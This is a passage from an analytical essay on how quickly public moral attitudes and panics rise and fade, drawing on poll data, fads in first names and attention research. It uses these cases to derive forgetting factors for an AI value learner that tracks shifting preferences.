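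| Fran and Dan Keller, Texas | 1991 | Both, 1992 | Released in 2013 and cleared in 2017 |

The McMartin prosecution was one of the longest and most expensive criminal cases in American history, and its failure made prosecutors elsewhere more cautious. Psychologists showed in experiments that repeated, suggestive questioning could lead young children to describe events that had never happened, and appeals courts began to take this into account. In 1992, Kenneth Lanning, an FBI specialist in crimes against children, reported that investigators had found little or no evidence of organised satanic abuse. By the mid-1990s, new prosecutions of this kind were rare.

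Some of the people convicted stayed in prison long after that. Amirault served about 18 years and the Kellers 21. Britain had its own panic about satanic abuse in the early 1990s, and Garland wrote in 2008 that people were still in prison because of it.

No pollster tracked belief in ritual abuse as Gallup tracked concern about drugs, so we don't know how quickly public opinion turned. Court records show how long the consequences of the day-care panic lasted, but they are a poor substitute for polls because prosecutors and judges took years to act. The McMartin case alone lasted nearly seven years from the first accusation to the last dropped charge, and public belief could have peaked at any point in that time.

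The day-care panic also shows that a panic can leave people's values unchanged. Americans condemned child abuse both before 1983 and after 1995, but many changed their beliefs about whether it was happening in day-care centres and what kind of evidence could prove it. Garland similarly distinguishes ritual abuse, claims of which he thinks were entirely unsubstantiated, from ordinary child abuse, which is real and common and would probably have led to new laws and safeguards without a panic.

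A value learner that recorded only hostility toward day-care workers would have registered a rapid change in values and then a rapid reversal. If it had also recorded each rater's factual beliefs, it could have traced both changes to those beliefs.

### Names that rise fast and fall fast

First names are useful for studying fads because governments have recorded them for over a century and parents seldom have a practical reason to prefer one to another. Berger and Le Mens (2009), in *How adoption speed affects the abandonment of cultural tastes*, analysed more than 100 years of names in France and the United States. They counted a name as abandoned when its popularity fell below 10% of its past maximum, and found that names that caught on faster were also abandoned faster. Expectant parents were more hesitant about names that had recently seen a sharp rise in popularity. Berger and Le Mens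 conclude that people avoid things that look like fads because they don't expect them to last.

Other researchers accept the pattern but doubt the explanation. Bentley and Ormerod (2009), in *Traditional models already explain adoption/abandonment pattern*, argue that ordinary diffusion models produce it. In these models, a practice spreads from person to person until the pool of potential adopters runs out. That assumption fits names poorly, because new parents refill the pool every year. Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012), in *You Name It*, instead treat a name as a kind of infection with delay and memory. In their model, names rise and fall at similar speeds without any assumption about how parents feel about fads.

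Whether this pattern extends to moral attitudes depends on what causes it. If names fall because people dislike looking faddish, the pattern should extend only to choices through which people express an identity. Berger thinks these include joining a social movement, and in *Why Things Become Unpopular* (2009) he says that speed of adoption should influence a movement's success too. If an infection model is right, the pattern might extend to anything people copy from one another, but only where the same delay and memory operate.

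### How attention fades

Popular attention to songs, films and scientific papers usually fades in two stages. It falls quickly while people stop talking about a work, and then slowly as others keep finding it in libraries, archives and playlists. A simple model tracks attention from conversation and attention from records separately. Conversation dies away at a yearly rate p and turns into records at a rate r, while attention from records fades at a slower rate q. If attention starts at 1, the amount left after t years is

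S(t) = [(p − q)e^(−(p + r)t) + r e^(−qt)] / (p + r − q)

With p = 0.75, r = 0.10 and q = 0.05, attention falls by half in the first year and to 11% after five years, but is still about 5% after twenty. This two-stage curve fits citations of 485,105 physics papers and nearly 1.7 million American patents better than a single exponential decline does. It also fits online attention to songs, films and athletes. Conversation is the main source of attention for about 5.6 years for songs and 20 to 30 years for athletes. However, the figures for songs, films and athletes compare older and newer ones at about the same date instead of following each over time, so an old song may get few plays today partly because it was less popular to begin with.

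The weights set by a forgetting factor λ follow a single exponential, so no value of λ can reproduce both stages of the two-stage curve. Concern about drugs looks roughly like that curve, with a steep fall in the first year and a long tail. But it rose again, from 6% in January 1995 to 17% two years later, which the formula cannot produce.

Public attention also rises and falls faster than it used to. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) tracked the 50 most used hashtags on Twitter, using about 43 billion tweets. A hashtag stayed in the top 50 for 17.5 hours on average in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Hashtags rose and fell more steeply, but their peaks did not become higher. The paper found similar acceleration in books over a century, cinema ticket sales over four decades, Google searches and Reddit comments.

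They explain this with a model in which topics compete for limited public attention. A topic grows as people imitate each other, then declines as they tire of it and newer topics take its place. When people produce and consume material faster, both stages get shorter. University College Cork's *Abundance of information narrows our collective attention span* stresses that the result is about the public as a whole, not how long any one person can concentrate.

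If moral alarms have accelerated in the same way, a forgetting rate based on the drug scare would be too slow for panics today, but there is little evidence that they have. Support for Black Lives Matter lost half of its 2020 rise in less than three months, somewhat faster than concern about drugs declined, but these figures come from different questions about different subjects. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found almost no acceleration in scientific citations or visits to Wikipedia pages, and suggest that systems concerned with knowledge depend less on popularity.

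### Whether moral attitudes behave like names

Statistics on first names count only the names given to new babies. When parents stop choosing a name, people who already have it keep it, so their number falls only slowly. Polls on moral questions count everyone's current view, including views formed decades ago. It would be closer to compare the names parents choose with the views of people reaching adulthood, which change the national average only slowly.

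Outside events also seem to affect moral opinion much more than they affect the choice of first names. Kessler and colleagues found that such events very rarely affect a name's popularity, but concern about drugs surged around a presidential speech, and support for Black Lives Matter was exceptionally high after George Floyd's murder. How long such a shift lasts may depend on what happens next, which can't be predicted from the speed of the rise.

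Some of the fast changes in moral attitudes described in earlier sections have lasted. Support for same-sex marriage, for example, rose fastest after 2009, and most of that gain remains. People may tire of a name because too many others have chosen it, but a moral view usually benefits from being widely shared, because agreement makes it easier to express and to put into law.

The findings on attention probably apply best to survey questions that measure attention. A sudden rise in the share of people naming an issue as the country's biggest problem is a good reason to expect a fall, because other problems compete for the same answer. A sudden rise in approval of a practice is a much weaker reason to expect one, because people can approve of one practice without ceasing to approve of another.

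Even the expectation about attention may depend too much on famous cases. Denrell and Kovács (2015), in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, note that most studies of fads cover only things that were once popular. They avoided this bias by following all 662,868 words that first appeared in the *New York Times* archive between 1990 and 2006, including misspellings. Most never caught on, and only about 3% were mentioned ten or more times in a year. Their simulations show that in a sample limited to words that rose and then fell, past growth can appear to cause further growth even when it has no effect.

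Histories of moral panics have the same weakness, because they leave out alarms that never spread or that became accepted concerns. Pollsters add to the problem when they start asking about a subject only after it becomes prominent. For example, Pew's series on Black Lives Matter begins close to a peak.

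## How the timescales compare

The table below compares nine cases from the earlier sections on the same measures. "Sustained" means over at least eight years, except for rises that ended sooner. The total change is measured from the first reading, or from the year given beside the case, to the furthest point the series has reached. The last column gives the longest time a series went without passing its previous record. M marks a figure taken directly from polls or test scores, E an estimate interpolated between readings, and U a figure that is unavailable because nobody took the readings.

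| Case | Fastest sustained change per year | Time to half of the total change | From peak to half-return | Longest reversal or stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of interracial marriage | +2.8 points, 1994–2004 (M) | 36 to 38 years (M) | No return (M) | 6 years (M) |
| Rejection of traditional roles for women | +2.3 points, 1977–1985 (M) | About 11 years (E) | Not reached (M) | At least 16 years (M) |
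| Support for same-sex marriage | +3.0 points, 2009–2018 (M) | 15 years (M) | Not reached (M) | 4 years (M) |
| Support for legal marijuana (GSS) | +2.4 points, 2006–2018 (M) | About 36 years (E) | About 5 years, after 1978 (E) | At most 28 years (M) |
| Support for the death penalty, from 1966 | +2.4 points, 1966–1976 (M) | About 8 years (E) | 13 to 19 years (M) | 32 years so far (M) |
| Fall in implicit sexuality bias | −0.015 on the IAT score, 2007–2020 (M) | About 7 years (E) | Not reached (M) | 4 years so far (M) |
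| Wanting less immigration, from 2020 | +6.8 points, over 4 years (M) | About 3 years (E) | Within 1 year (M) | Not applicable |
| Support for Black Lives Matter, 2020 | U | U | Under 3 months (E) | Not applicable |
| Naming drugs as the top problem, 1989 | +36 points in 4 months (M) | U | 4 to 5 months (E) | Not applicable |

The table omits the day-care panic because no pollster tracked belief in it, so every cell would be a U. It also omits first names, because counts of new babies' names measure something different from polls of everyone's current opinion.

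### Where the timescales separate and where they overlap

The time a series took to lose half its rise after peaking separates the cases best. The last three cases in the table did so within a year. Support for the death penalty took more than a decade, and four of the other series have not lost half their gains. Only marijuana falls in between, losing half its gain in about five years after 1978, though that gain was only 11 points.

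The fastest sustained rates of change were similar in all five long-running poll series, between 2.3 and 3.0 points a year. The marijuana and death penalty series, the two with reversals of a decade or more, both had a highest rate of 2.4, almost the same as the series on women's roles. These changes are unusually fast. Smith's *Is There Real Opinion Change?* (1994) reports on 137 GSS attitude questions followed for an average of 15 years. Those with a steady trend moved by an average of 1.1 points a year, and only 6% of them moved by more than 2.5.

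The measured time for an attitude to complete half of its total change depends heavily on when pollsters began asking. Gallup first asked about same-sex marriage in 1996, when support was already 27%, and support was halfway from there to its peak 15 years later. The GSS first asked about same-sex relations in 1973, and the share answering "not wrong at all" took about 34 years to get halfway. The questions differ, but much of the gap comes from 18 flat years that the GSS covers and Gallup's series does not.

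The speed of a change in moral attitudes in its first years doesn't always show whether it will last. In the first eight years of two Gallup series, support for legal marijuana rose 16 points, from 12% to 28%, and support for same-sex marriage rose 15 points, from 27% to 42%. Support for legal marijuana then declined for about a decade, while support for same-sex marriage slipped for five years before gaining almost 30 points more.

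### Speed of the rise

In *The Logic of Fashion Cycles*, Acerbi, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2012) simulated a population in which practices and people's preferences for them changed together. Practices that spread quickly were also abandoned quickly. If moral opinion behaved the same way, a fast rise would suggest that a fast decline was coming. Concern about drugs, support for Black Lives Matter and the wish for less immigration all fit this pattern.

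In a 1994 paper, Smith tested the idea on real survey data by searching the GSS from 1972 to 1991 for changes of at least 10 points in one year or 15 in two. He found 36 among about 2,600 intervals. He attributes 14 to events such as the Gulf War, 10 to changes in the survey (mostly the order of the questions) and two to a mixture of both. Only four belonged to long-term trends. Another four followed election or business cycles, and two had no clear explanation.

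Even those four overstate how fast lasting change happens. Approval of suicide for people with an incurable disease rose from 49% to 59.5% between 1989 and 1990, but the 14-year trend implied a rise of about two points, so Smith attributes the rest to sampling error. Jumps in opinion also usually reverse. The share of Americans who wanted more defence spending rose by about 31 points between 1978 and 1980, as Iran held American hostages and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, but was back at its old level by 1982.

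Smith assigned these causes himself, after the fact, and 13 of the 36 changes were in confidence in institutions, which is more volatile than moral opinion. Approval of interracial marriage may be a counterexample, because it kept the gain from its jump in the mid-1990s, if that jump was real. Slow rises can also reverse, as support for marijuana did after growing by only two points a year. A jump of ten points in a year is therefore a good reason to look for an event or a change in the survey, but a rate of two or three points a year is weak evidence about whether a rise will last.

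### Young people moving first

Several lasting changes began among the young. The sociologists Baldassarri and Park reproduce a graph by Fischer and Hout that covers approval of married women working for pay from 1936 to 2000. Younger people and city dwellers approved earlier than older people and those in small towns. The pattern for interracial marriage looks similar, with approval in 1991 far higher among adults under 30 than among those over 50.

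Implicit bias is the main counterexample to this sign. Young people led the decline in bias before 2020 and then led the increase, so an analyst who relied on this sign in 2019 would have expected bias to keep falling. Same-sex marriage is a partial exception. Young people were more supportive throughout, but Lee and Mutz found that support grew about equally among young and old.

Davis (1979), in *Conservative Weather in a Liberalizing Climate*, explains why a difference in views between generations is weak evidence about the direction of current change. He followed 13 volatile questions from the General Social Survey between 1972 and 1978. Younger and better-educated people tended to be more liberal, so generational replacement was slowly making opinion more liberal. But over those six years, people of all ages and education levels became more conservative on many of the questions, and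 Davis found no sign that the young or the educated moved ahead of the rest. He calls the slow effect of replacement a change in climate and the shorter shift a change in weather. Eleven of the 13 questions were about government spending, so the result may not apply to moral questions.

The age gap gives a rough forecast of how much replacement will contribute. For same-sex marriage, replacement adds about 0.4 points a year, too little to outweigh a shift of one or two points a year in the opposite direction.

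### Both parties moving together

Baldassarri and Park, in *Was there a culture war?*, compared Democrats and Republicans on 78 questions from the GSS and the American National Election Studies, another long-running academic survey, between 1972 and 2016. For each subject area they fitted a model that, leaving out independents, looks like this:

logit(share giving the liberal answer) = a + b × time + c × Democrat + d × (time × Democrat)

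"Democrat" is 1 for Democrats and 0 for Republicans, so b is the trend among Republicans and b + d is the trend among Democrats. On economic and civil rights questions, b was negative and b + d was positive, so Republicans became more conservative while Democrats became more liberal. On moral questions, both were positive, so both parties became more liberal, though Republicans did so more slowly. Opinion moved in a liberal direction on 93% of the moral questions with a statistically clear trend, compared with 50% of those on civil rights and 38% of those on the economy.

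Support for laws against employment discrimination toward gay people went through the full sequence. In the late 1980s, about half of each party favoured them. Democrats then became more supportive while Republicans did not, and a wide gap opened. Republicans began to follow in the late 1990s, and by 2012 the gap had almost closed, with four-fifths of the public in favour.

This sign is hard to use early because only Democrats are moving in the first years, so a change that both parties will eventually accept looks the same as one that will permanently divide them. By the time Republicans follow, much of the change is over. Some of the later convergence also follows arithmetically from high overall support. If the parties are equally large and 80% of the public agrees, at least 60% of Republicans must agree, so the gap cannot exceed 40 points.

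Abortion is the clearest case of both parties moving together and then splitting. Approval of legal abortion grew in both during the 1970s, but in the late 1980s Republicans turned against it while Democrats became still more supportive. Support for same-sex marriage rose in both parties until about 2021, when it began to fall among Republicans. Joint movement can also be brief. Baldassarri and Park note that supporters of both parties share the short-term ups and downs on most issues, and the drop after 2024 in the share of people wanting less immigration was too large to have come from Republicans alone. Joint movement would be informative only if it lasted many years, and by then the overall trend in opinion would provide much the same information.

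### A change in the law

Legal change has no consistent relation to how long a shift in opinion lasts. Anti-gay bias fell faster after states legalised same-sex marriage, and most of that decline has lasted. But approval of interracial marriage rose no faster after *Loving v. Virginia* than before it, and the 1986 crack sentencing law long outlasted the alarm about drugs. National support for legal marijuana jumped after the first two states legalised it, but most of that gain disappeared within a year.

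The abortion questions in the GSS come closer to a controlled test. The Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide in *Roe v. Wade* on 22 January 1973, weeks before that year's interviews. Davis reports, for each of six reasons, the share of respondents who thought abortion should be legal.

| Reason | 1972 | 1973 | 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman's health is seriously endangered | 86.9% | 92.3% | 90.6% |
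| Pregnancy resulting from rape | 79.1% | 83.5% | 83.2% |
| Strong chance of a serious defect in the baby | 78.6% | 84.5% | 82.0% |
| The family cannot afford more children | 48.8% | 53.4% | 47.4% |
| The woman does not want to marry the father | 43.5% | 49.1% | 41.1% |
| A married woman wants no more children | 39.7% | 47.7% | 40.3% |

Approval rose on all six questions between 1972 and 1973. The ruling probably caused much of that rise. Smith (1994) found that approval rose only among the 85% of respondents who had heard of the ruling, and that the link between hearing of it and approving held after he controlled for education, churchgoing, age and sex. Five years later, approval had kept most of its gain for the first three reasons, but for the other three it had lost nearly all of the gain or fallen below its 1972 level. Approval for the first three reasons was already close to 80% or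 higher before the ruling, so the Court may have made a lasting difference mainly where most people already agreed with it, but this is a guess based on only six closely related questions.

### Persistence in panels

Attitudes to gay rights fit this sign well. Kiley and Vaisey found lasting individual change in panel data from 2006 to 2014, and support for same-sex marriage kept rising until 2022.

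Attitudes to marijuana fit this pattern badly. Support for legalization was rising at its fastest in the same years, but Kiley and Vaisey found only weak evidence of lasting individual change and concluded that generational replacement was the main cause. However, support in the GSS grew by 2.4 points a year between 2006 and 2018, and even the most extreme replacement in the first section's invented town could add only 1.7 points a year. Many adults must therefore have changed their minds, and the panel surveys mostly failed to detect it.

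Panels also produce false positives. Confidence in the executive branch scored highest because the president had changed, and it would presumably change again with the next one. Questions about government spending also scored high, but like Gallup's question on immigration, they are relative, so a change in policy alone can shift the answers. Persistence therefore works best for questions about a fixed practice, and observing it takes about four years of interviews.

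### Hindsight, unfinished changes and famous cases

The labels used to test these signs come from hindsight, and some have already changed, so a sign that fits today's labels may not fit those of 2036. In data up to 1990, the shift in attitudes to marijuana looked like a transient swing, and in 1994 the rise in support for the death penalty looked lasting. Scholars' judgements about party politics have changed just as quickly. Baldassarri and Park recall that, around the turn of the century, moral issues seemed about to become as divisive as economic ones. With another decade of data, they concluded that Republicans tended to catch up with Democrats on moral questions. In the decade since their data end, Republican support for same-sex marriage has risen and then dropped by 18 points.

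Recent changes have also had less time to reverse. Suppose a change counts as lasting only if it has survived for 20 years. Approval of interracial marriage had gained 72 of its 90 points by 2004, so most of that change counts as lasting. Support for same-sex marriage had gained only 15 of its 44 points by then. The other 29 points, which include the whole period of fastest change, are too recent to judge. If we compare the two as finished changes, we treat the recent gains as permanent just because they haven't had time to reverse.

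Finally, the nine cases are not a random sample of moral questions. Pollsters and scholars pay most attention to large or surprising movements, and Denrell and Kovács found the same bias in studies of fads. A question on which opinion rose by six points over a decade and then fell back would probably not be in the table. Such questions are also difficult to count, because the total depends on how large a change must be to qualify. In *Reassessing Public Opinion Stability*, Barabas criticises an influential 1992 study by Page and Shapiro for ignoring changes of less than six points. Two simple random samples of 1,500 people can detect a difference of about 3.6 points, so the six-point rule counts some real changes as stability.

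### How often trends continue

To avoid relying on famous cases, researchers can follow many questions at once and count how often a trend continued. The most useful figure for a designer would be how often a trend that had lasted five years continued for another five. None of the studies discussed here reports that figure, though some report similar ones.

Davis had earlier examined 160 GSS questions asked in at least four rounds between 1972 and 1977. For about half, the answers showed no change that samples of 1,500 could detect, and for another quarter they might have been changing. For the remaining quarter, the answers clearly changed, and in almost two-thirds of those cases they moved in a consistent direction. So only about one question in six had a clear trend over the five years. This is a base rate for finding a trend, and cannot be used to estimate how many of the trends continued.

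*Liberal and Conservative Trends in the United States Since World War II* (Smith, 1989) comes closest to providing a base rate for how often attitude trends continue. Smith collected 455 series on liberal and conservative issues, of which 176 had readings both before and after 1974. These 176 ran for 21 years on average, or roughly a decade on each side. Of the 126 that had a clear direction before 1974, 46 (36.5%) moved in the opposite direction afterwards.

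Many of the others levelled off. Smith reports that 31% of all 176 series, or about 55, kept the same classification (liberal, conservative or no direction). Even if all 55 were moving before 1974, only 44% of the 126 early trends continued in the same direction. His figures imply that about 101 of the early trends were liberal and 25 conservative. Of these, 36 liberal trends (36%) and 10 conservative trends (40%) reversed, so neither direction was clearly more durable, though Smith warns that many of the conservative trends rested on few readings.

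These figures probably exaggerate how often trends reverse. Smith split the series at 1974 because many liberal trends seemed to have stalled around then, and a randomly chosen year would probably have produced fewer reversals. Forecasts by Strimling and colleagues were more accurate on average when they extended past trends than when they assumed no change. This suggests that trends tend to continue, but it does not show how many individual trends did.

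In Smith's data, whether a trend reversed depended heavily on its subject. Trends reversed on all six abortion questions and on many questions about crime, drugs and divorce, but on only one question about race or feminism. An analyst in 1973 might well have expected abortion and feminism to move together, because the same people tended to take the liberal side on both and both trends had been rising. Even feminism's steadier trend could still stall later. Liberal answers to the GSS question on women's roles stopped rising five years after Smith's paper and reached no new high for at least 16 years.

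## Turning a timescale into a forgetting rate

A designer who knows how fast past changes happened and how long swings lasted can use the formulas below to calculate how a learner with any forgetting factor λ would have responded to them. The formulas apply to the simple learner from the first section, which keeps one estimate of public opinion and here updates it once a year.

### Lag and absorption

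When opinion rises steadily by b points a year, the estimate follows at a distance. Suppose it is L points behind after this year's update. By next year opinion has risen by another b points, so the gap is L + b. Because the old estimate keeps a weight of λ, the update leaves a share λ of that gap. Once the lag has settled, what remains is L again, so L = λ(L + b), which gives

lag = b × λ/(1 − λ)

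Now suppose opinion jumps by h points, stays there for D yearly surveys and then returns to its old level. Each update again leaves a share λ of the gap, so after D updates the gap is h × λ^D. The estimate has therefore absorbed

h × (1 − λ^D)

The table uses a trend of 1.7 points a year, the average rise in support for same-sex marriage from 1996 to 2022. The 15-point swing matches the 2025 jump in answers to Gallup's question about the country's moral values. The last column shows the same swing lasting ten years, slightly less than the time over which support for legal marijuana fell after 1978.

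| λ per year | Lag on the trend | Absorbed from a one-year swing | Absorbed from a ten-year swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 points | 7.5 points | 15.0 points |
| 0.8 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 15.3 | 1.5 | 9.8 |

The lag in years is λ/(1 − λ), however fast opinion is moving. On a steady trend, a learner with λ = 0.5 gives the opinion of one year ago, and one with λ = 0.9 gives that of nine years ago. After n years of a new trend, the lag has reached a share 1 − λ^n of its final size. If support for same-sex marriage had risen in a straight line from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, the learner with λ = 0.9 would have estimated it at about 57% in 2022.

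A long memory filters out a one-year swing much better than a ten-year one. To absorb no more than 3 points of the ten-year swing, the learner would need λ = 0.978. With that setting, it would have registered only 11 of the 44 points of change over the 26 years of the same-sex marriage example.

A long memory also spreads out the effect of a swing instead of removing it. If attitudes rise 15 points for one year and then return to their old level, the estimate's yearly errors add up to 15 points for any λ below 1. Spreading the error over more years helps if a system changes its behaviour only when the estimate crosses a threshold, but it helps much less if every small error does harm.

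### What accuracy alone would choose

The table does not show which λ is best, because that depends on how noisy the surveys are. Gallup's margin of ±4 points at the 95% level corresponds to a standard error of about 2 points, or a variance R of about 4. Averaging over past surveys reduces this variance to R(1 − λ)/(1 + λ). Adding the squared lag gives the learner's average squared error:

b²λ²/(1 − λ)² + R(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

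*When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (2026), a paper on training neural networks, derives this formula in an appendix and shows that the error is smallest where

b²λ(1 + λ)² = R(1 − λ)³

With b = 1.7 and R = 4, the best λ is about 0.29, which is a memory length of 1.4 years.

| λ | Squared lag | Remaining sampling variance | Total | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (newest survey only) | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 points |
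| 0.29 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 46.2 | 0.4 | 46.7 | 6.8 |
| 0.9 | 234.1 | 0.2 | 234.3 | 15.3 |

Even λ = 0.5 does slightly worse than using only the newest survey. Forgetting too slowly increases error far more than forgetting too fast. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026) finds the same asymmetry in a related regression model, where overestimating the drift adds error roughly in proportion to the mistake, while underestimating it makes the squared lag grow with the square of the mistake.

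A λ of 0.9 is hard to defend on grounds of accuracy. With Gallup's sampling error, it is the best choice only if opinion moves by 0.035 points a year, or 3.5 points in a century. If the trend is 1.7 points a year, the survey would need a standard error of 97 points, which is impossible because even a survey of one person has a standard error of at most 50. At that trend, a λ of 0.8 would suit a yearly survey of about three people.

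For slow trends the best choice is close to

1 − λ = (4b²/R)^(1/3)

so doubling the memory length requires eight times the noise variance. *When Does Pooling Pay?* (2025), which deals with forecasting demand for goods that sell only now and then, reaches the same two-thirds power of the trend for yes-or-no data.

We can test learners on real data using Gallup's May polls on same-sex marriage from 2006 to 2026. Each learner below starts at the 2006 figure of 42% and uses its estimate each year to predict the next poll.

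| λ | Typical error in predicting the next poll | Estimate after the 2018 poll (67%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 points | 67% |
| 0.3 | 3.9 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 7.5 | 58% |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 52% |

The shortest memory performs best, slightly better than λ = 0.3 and much better than λ = 0.9. This is one series, chosen because opinion moved a long way. A question on which opinion hardly changed would favour a longer memory. A learner could estimate the trend separately and add it to its forecast, which would remove most of the lag while the trend lasted.

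### Whether a swing is an error

These calculations count only sampling error as noise. If opinion really moves by 15 points for a year, a learner meant to track current opinion should follow it. With λ = 0.9, its estimate moves by only 1.5 points, so it is wrong by 13.5 points about that year's opinion. If the learner is instead meant to estimate the opinion that will remain after the swing, the same estimate is wrong by only 1.5 points. The two errors add up to 15 points for every λ, so reducing one always increases the other.

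Polls can show that opinion moved and later moved back. But which error matters, and so whether the estimate should include the year in between, depends on what the designer wants the system to do. A chatbot that summarises current public opinion should include it. A designer whose system makes decisions that are hard to undo might reasonably leave it out, because some of the laws from past panics survived for so long.

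Treating swings as noise lengthens the best memory, though by less than one might expect. Suppose a one-year swing of 15 points, up or down, occurs at random in one year out of ten. These swings add 15²/10, or 22.5, to the noise variance R, raising it from 4 to 26.5.

| Trend | Best λ, counting only sampling error | Best λ, counting swings as noise too |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 points a year | 0.29 (memory 1.4 years) | 0.50 (2 years) |
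| 0.4 points a year | 0.60 (2.5 years) | 0.76 (4 years) |

The slower trend is roughly what generational replacement alone now adds to support for same-sex marriage. A designer would have to weight each squared point of noise about 350 times as heavily as a squared point of lag to arrive at λ = 0.9 with the faster trend. Someone could hold that view about a system with great power over people's lives, but it is a moral and practical judgement, and a designer who picks 0.9 because it sounds cautious makes that judgement without realising it.

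The formula that Son and colleagues use to set their discount factor makes the opposite judgement. Their theory recommends

γ = 1 − √(B/(dT))

where T is the number of time steps, d is the number of parameters in the model, and B is an upper limit on the total distance the true preferences travel. Suppose one population moves 15 points and stays there, while another moves 15 points and comes back. The second has travelled twice as far, so 1 − γ is larger by a factor of √2. If the formula gives γ = 0.95 for the lasting change, it gives 0.93 for the swing. It therefore recommends faster forgetting for the population that ended where it began.

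This is consistent with their aim of matching present preferences, which might have moved in any direction. But their experiments do not test how much harm forgetting does when a change reverses, because in each simulated dataset preferences move from one state to another and stay there. In one set of experiments, Son and colleagues choose γ using the date of the change. A change 50 steps before the present gives γ = 0.91, and one 20 steps before gives 0.77. Developers working with real feedback would not know that date or whether the change would last.

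### Muth's random walk

A steady trend poorly describes opinion that drifts in unpredictable directions. The alternative that is simplest to solve is a random walk, in which opinion moves by a random amount each year and has no tendency to return to earlier levels. Each survey measures opinion with some noise.

Economists worked out the best forgetting factor for this case while studying income. In the 1950s Milton Friedman proposed that people forecast their income by averaging past income with exponentially declining weights. According to QuantEcon's online lecture *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, Friedman justified the scheme only informally. In 1960 John Muth worked backwards from the scheme and found a process for which it gives the best possible linear forecasts, a random walk plus noise. Lang (1987) points out in *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts*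 that the result was already implicit in Wold's 1938 doctoral thesis.

The best λ depends only on q, the variance of the yearly drift (Q) divided by the variance of the noise (R). The derivation takes four steps:

1. Let P be the variance of the learner's error just before a new survey arrives. The best weight to give the survey is K = P/(P + R), which is large when the learner is unsure and small when the survey is noisy.
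2. The survey reduces the error variance to (1 − K)P, and a year of drift then adds Q.
3. Once these effects balance, P = (1 − K)P + Q, so KP = Q.
4. Step 1 implies P = KR/(1 − K). Substituting this into step 3 gives K² + qK − q = 0.

The positive solution is

K = (−q + √(q² + 4q))/2

and λ = 1 − K. In QuantEcon's worked example, the drift has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise a standard deviation of 5, so q = 1/25. The formula gives K = 0.181 and λ = 0.819.

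Turning the formula round gives q = (1 − λ)²/λ, which shows how much drift each λ assumes.

| λ per year | q | Typical yearly drift if R = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 points |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.21 |

As with the steady trend, λ = 0.9 is best only for opinion that barely moves.

In Muth's account, permanent income follows the random walk, and transitory income is the noise. In opinion data, a swing that affects only one survey counts as noise, just like sampling error. A swing that lasts ten yearly surveys looks like a permanent change followed ten years later by an opposite one. The time between surveys therefore determines what counts as transient. A scare that lasts a year is noise in a yearly series, but in a monthly series it spans twelve readings and the model treats it as permanent. A designer who moves from yearly to monthly data and estimates λ again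 changes the target of the estimate as well as its precision.

### Estimating λ from opinion data

The random walk plus noise is the same model as ARIMA(0,1,1), the simple forecasting model described in the section on implicit bias. The ARIMA parameter θ equals the forgetting factor λ, so anyone with a long series of opinion data can estimate λ by fitting that model.

Pollock, in *The Integrated Moving-Average Model IMA(1, 1)*, shows how the data reveal θ. If one survey happens to read too high, the change leading up to it is too large and the next change is too small. Noise therefore makes successive changes negatively correlated, while genuine random drift does not. The correlation ρ between one year's change and the next is

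ρ = −θ/(1 + θ²)

It is 0 when the surveys have no noise and approaches −0.5 when they are almost entirely noise.

In Gallup's May polls on same-sex marriage from 2006 to 2026, this correlation is about −0.10, which gives λ = 0.11. A second method uses the variance of the changes, which is about 13. Sampling error should account for 2R, or 8, of that because each change involves two polls. That leaves about 5 for real drift, so q is about 1.2 and λ is 0.35. Both methods leave out the average rise of 1.15 points a year, which a learner would have to add back to its forecasts.

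The two estimates differ because 20 changes is a very small sample. The margin of error on the correlation is roughly ±0.4, wide enough to cover almost every λ from 0 to 0.9. Long memories are especially hard to tell apart from the correlation, since λ = 0.8 implies −0.488 and λ = 0.9 implies −0.497. Fitting the whole model at once is more efficient. The usual approximation for the standard error of θ is √((1 − θ²)/n), where n is the number of changes. With θ = 0.5, that gives a margin of about ±0.4 for 20 yearly changes and about ±0.1 for 18 years of monthly ones.

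Charlesworth and colleagues have made 18 years of monthly Project Implicit data and their analysis scripts public. Their software selected ARIMA(0,1,1) for one of 14 series, explicit attitudes toward transgender people. It selected the same model with seasonal terms for two others, implicit attitudes on body weight and explicit attitudes on skin tone. The paper lists the form of each model but not the value of θ, so a designer would have to run the scripts to get it.

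A θ estimated from these data would be per month. A monthly θ of 0.9 has a half-life of under seven months, and θ would have to be just above 0.99 to match λ = 0.9 a year. The estimate would reflect changes in who visits the website as well as changes in attitudes.

A fitted value can go out of date too. When the data ran to 2024 instead of 2020, the software selected a different model for explicit attitudes on disability, which added three terms for carrying over past changes and one for seasonal variation to the earlier ARIMA(0,1,1) model. Open data can therefore supply a λ that would have suited the past but may not suit the next few years.

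### From years to comparisons

AI developers usually collect feedback continuously, often as comparisons between pairs of answers. If a learner updates after every comparison and receives N of them a year, the forgetting factor per comparison is

λ per comparison = (λ per year)^(1/N)

For λ = 0.9 a year and a million comparisons a year, the λ per comparison is 0.9^(1/1,000,000), or about 1 − 1.05 × 10⁻⁷. If a developer set λ to 0.9999 per comparison, which looks like very slow forgetting, the half-life would be about 6,900 comparisons, or two and a half days.

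Half-lives are easier to convert than forgetting factors. At this rate of feedback, a half-life of 6.6 years is 6.6 million comparisons. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models* (2024) notes that people usually express the forgetting factor as a half-life.

If the forgetting factor is fixed per comparison, the yearly rate of forgetting changes with the number of comparisons per year. The table holds the per-comparison factor at the value that gives a yearly factor of 0.9 with a million comparisons a year.

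| Comparisons a year | λ per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 66 years |
| 1 million | 0.90 | 6.6 years |
| 3 million | 0.73 | 2.2 years |
| 10 million | 0.35 | 8 months |
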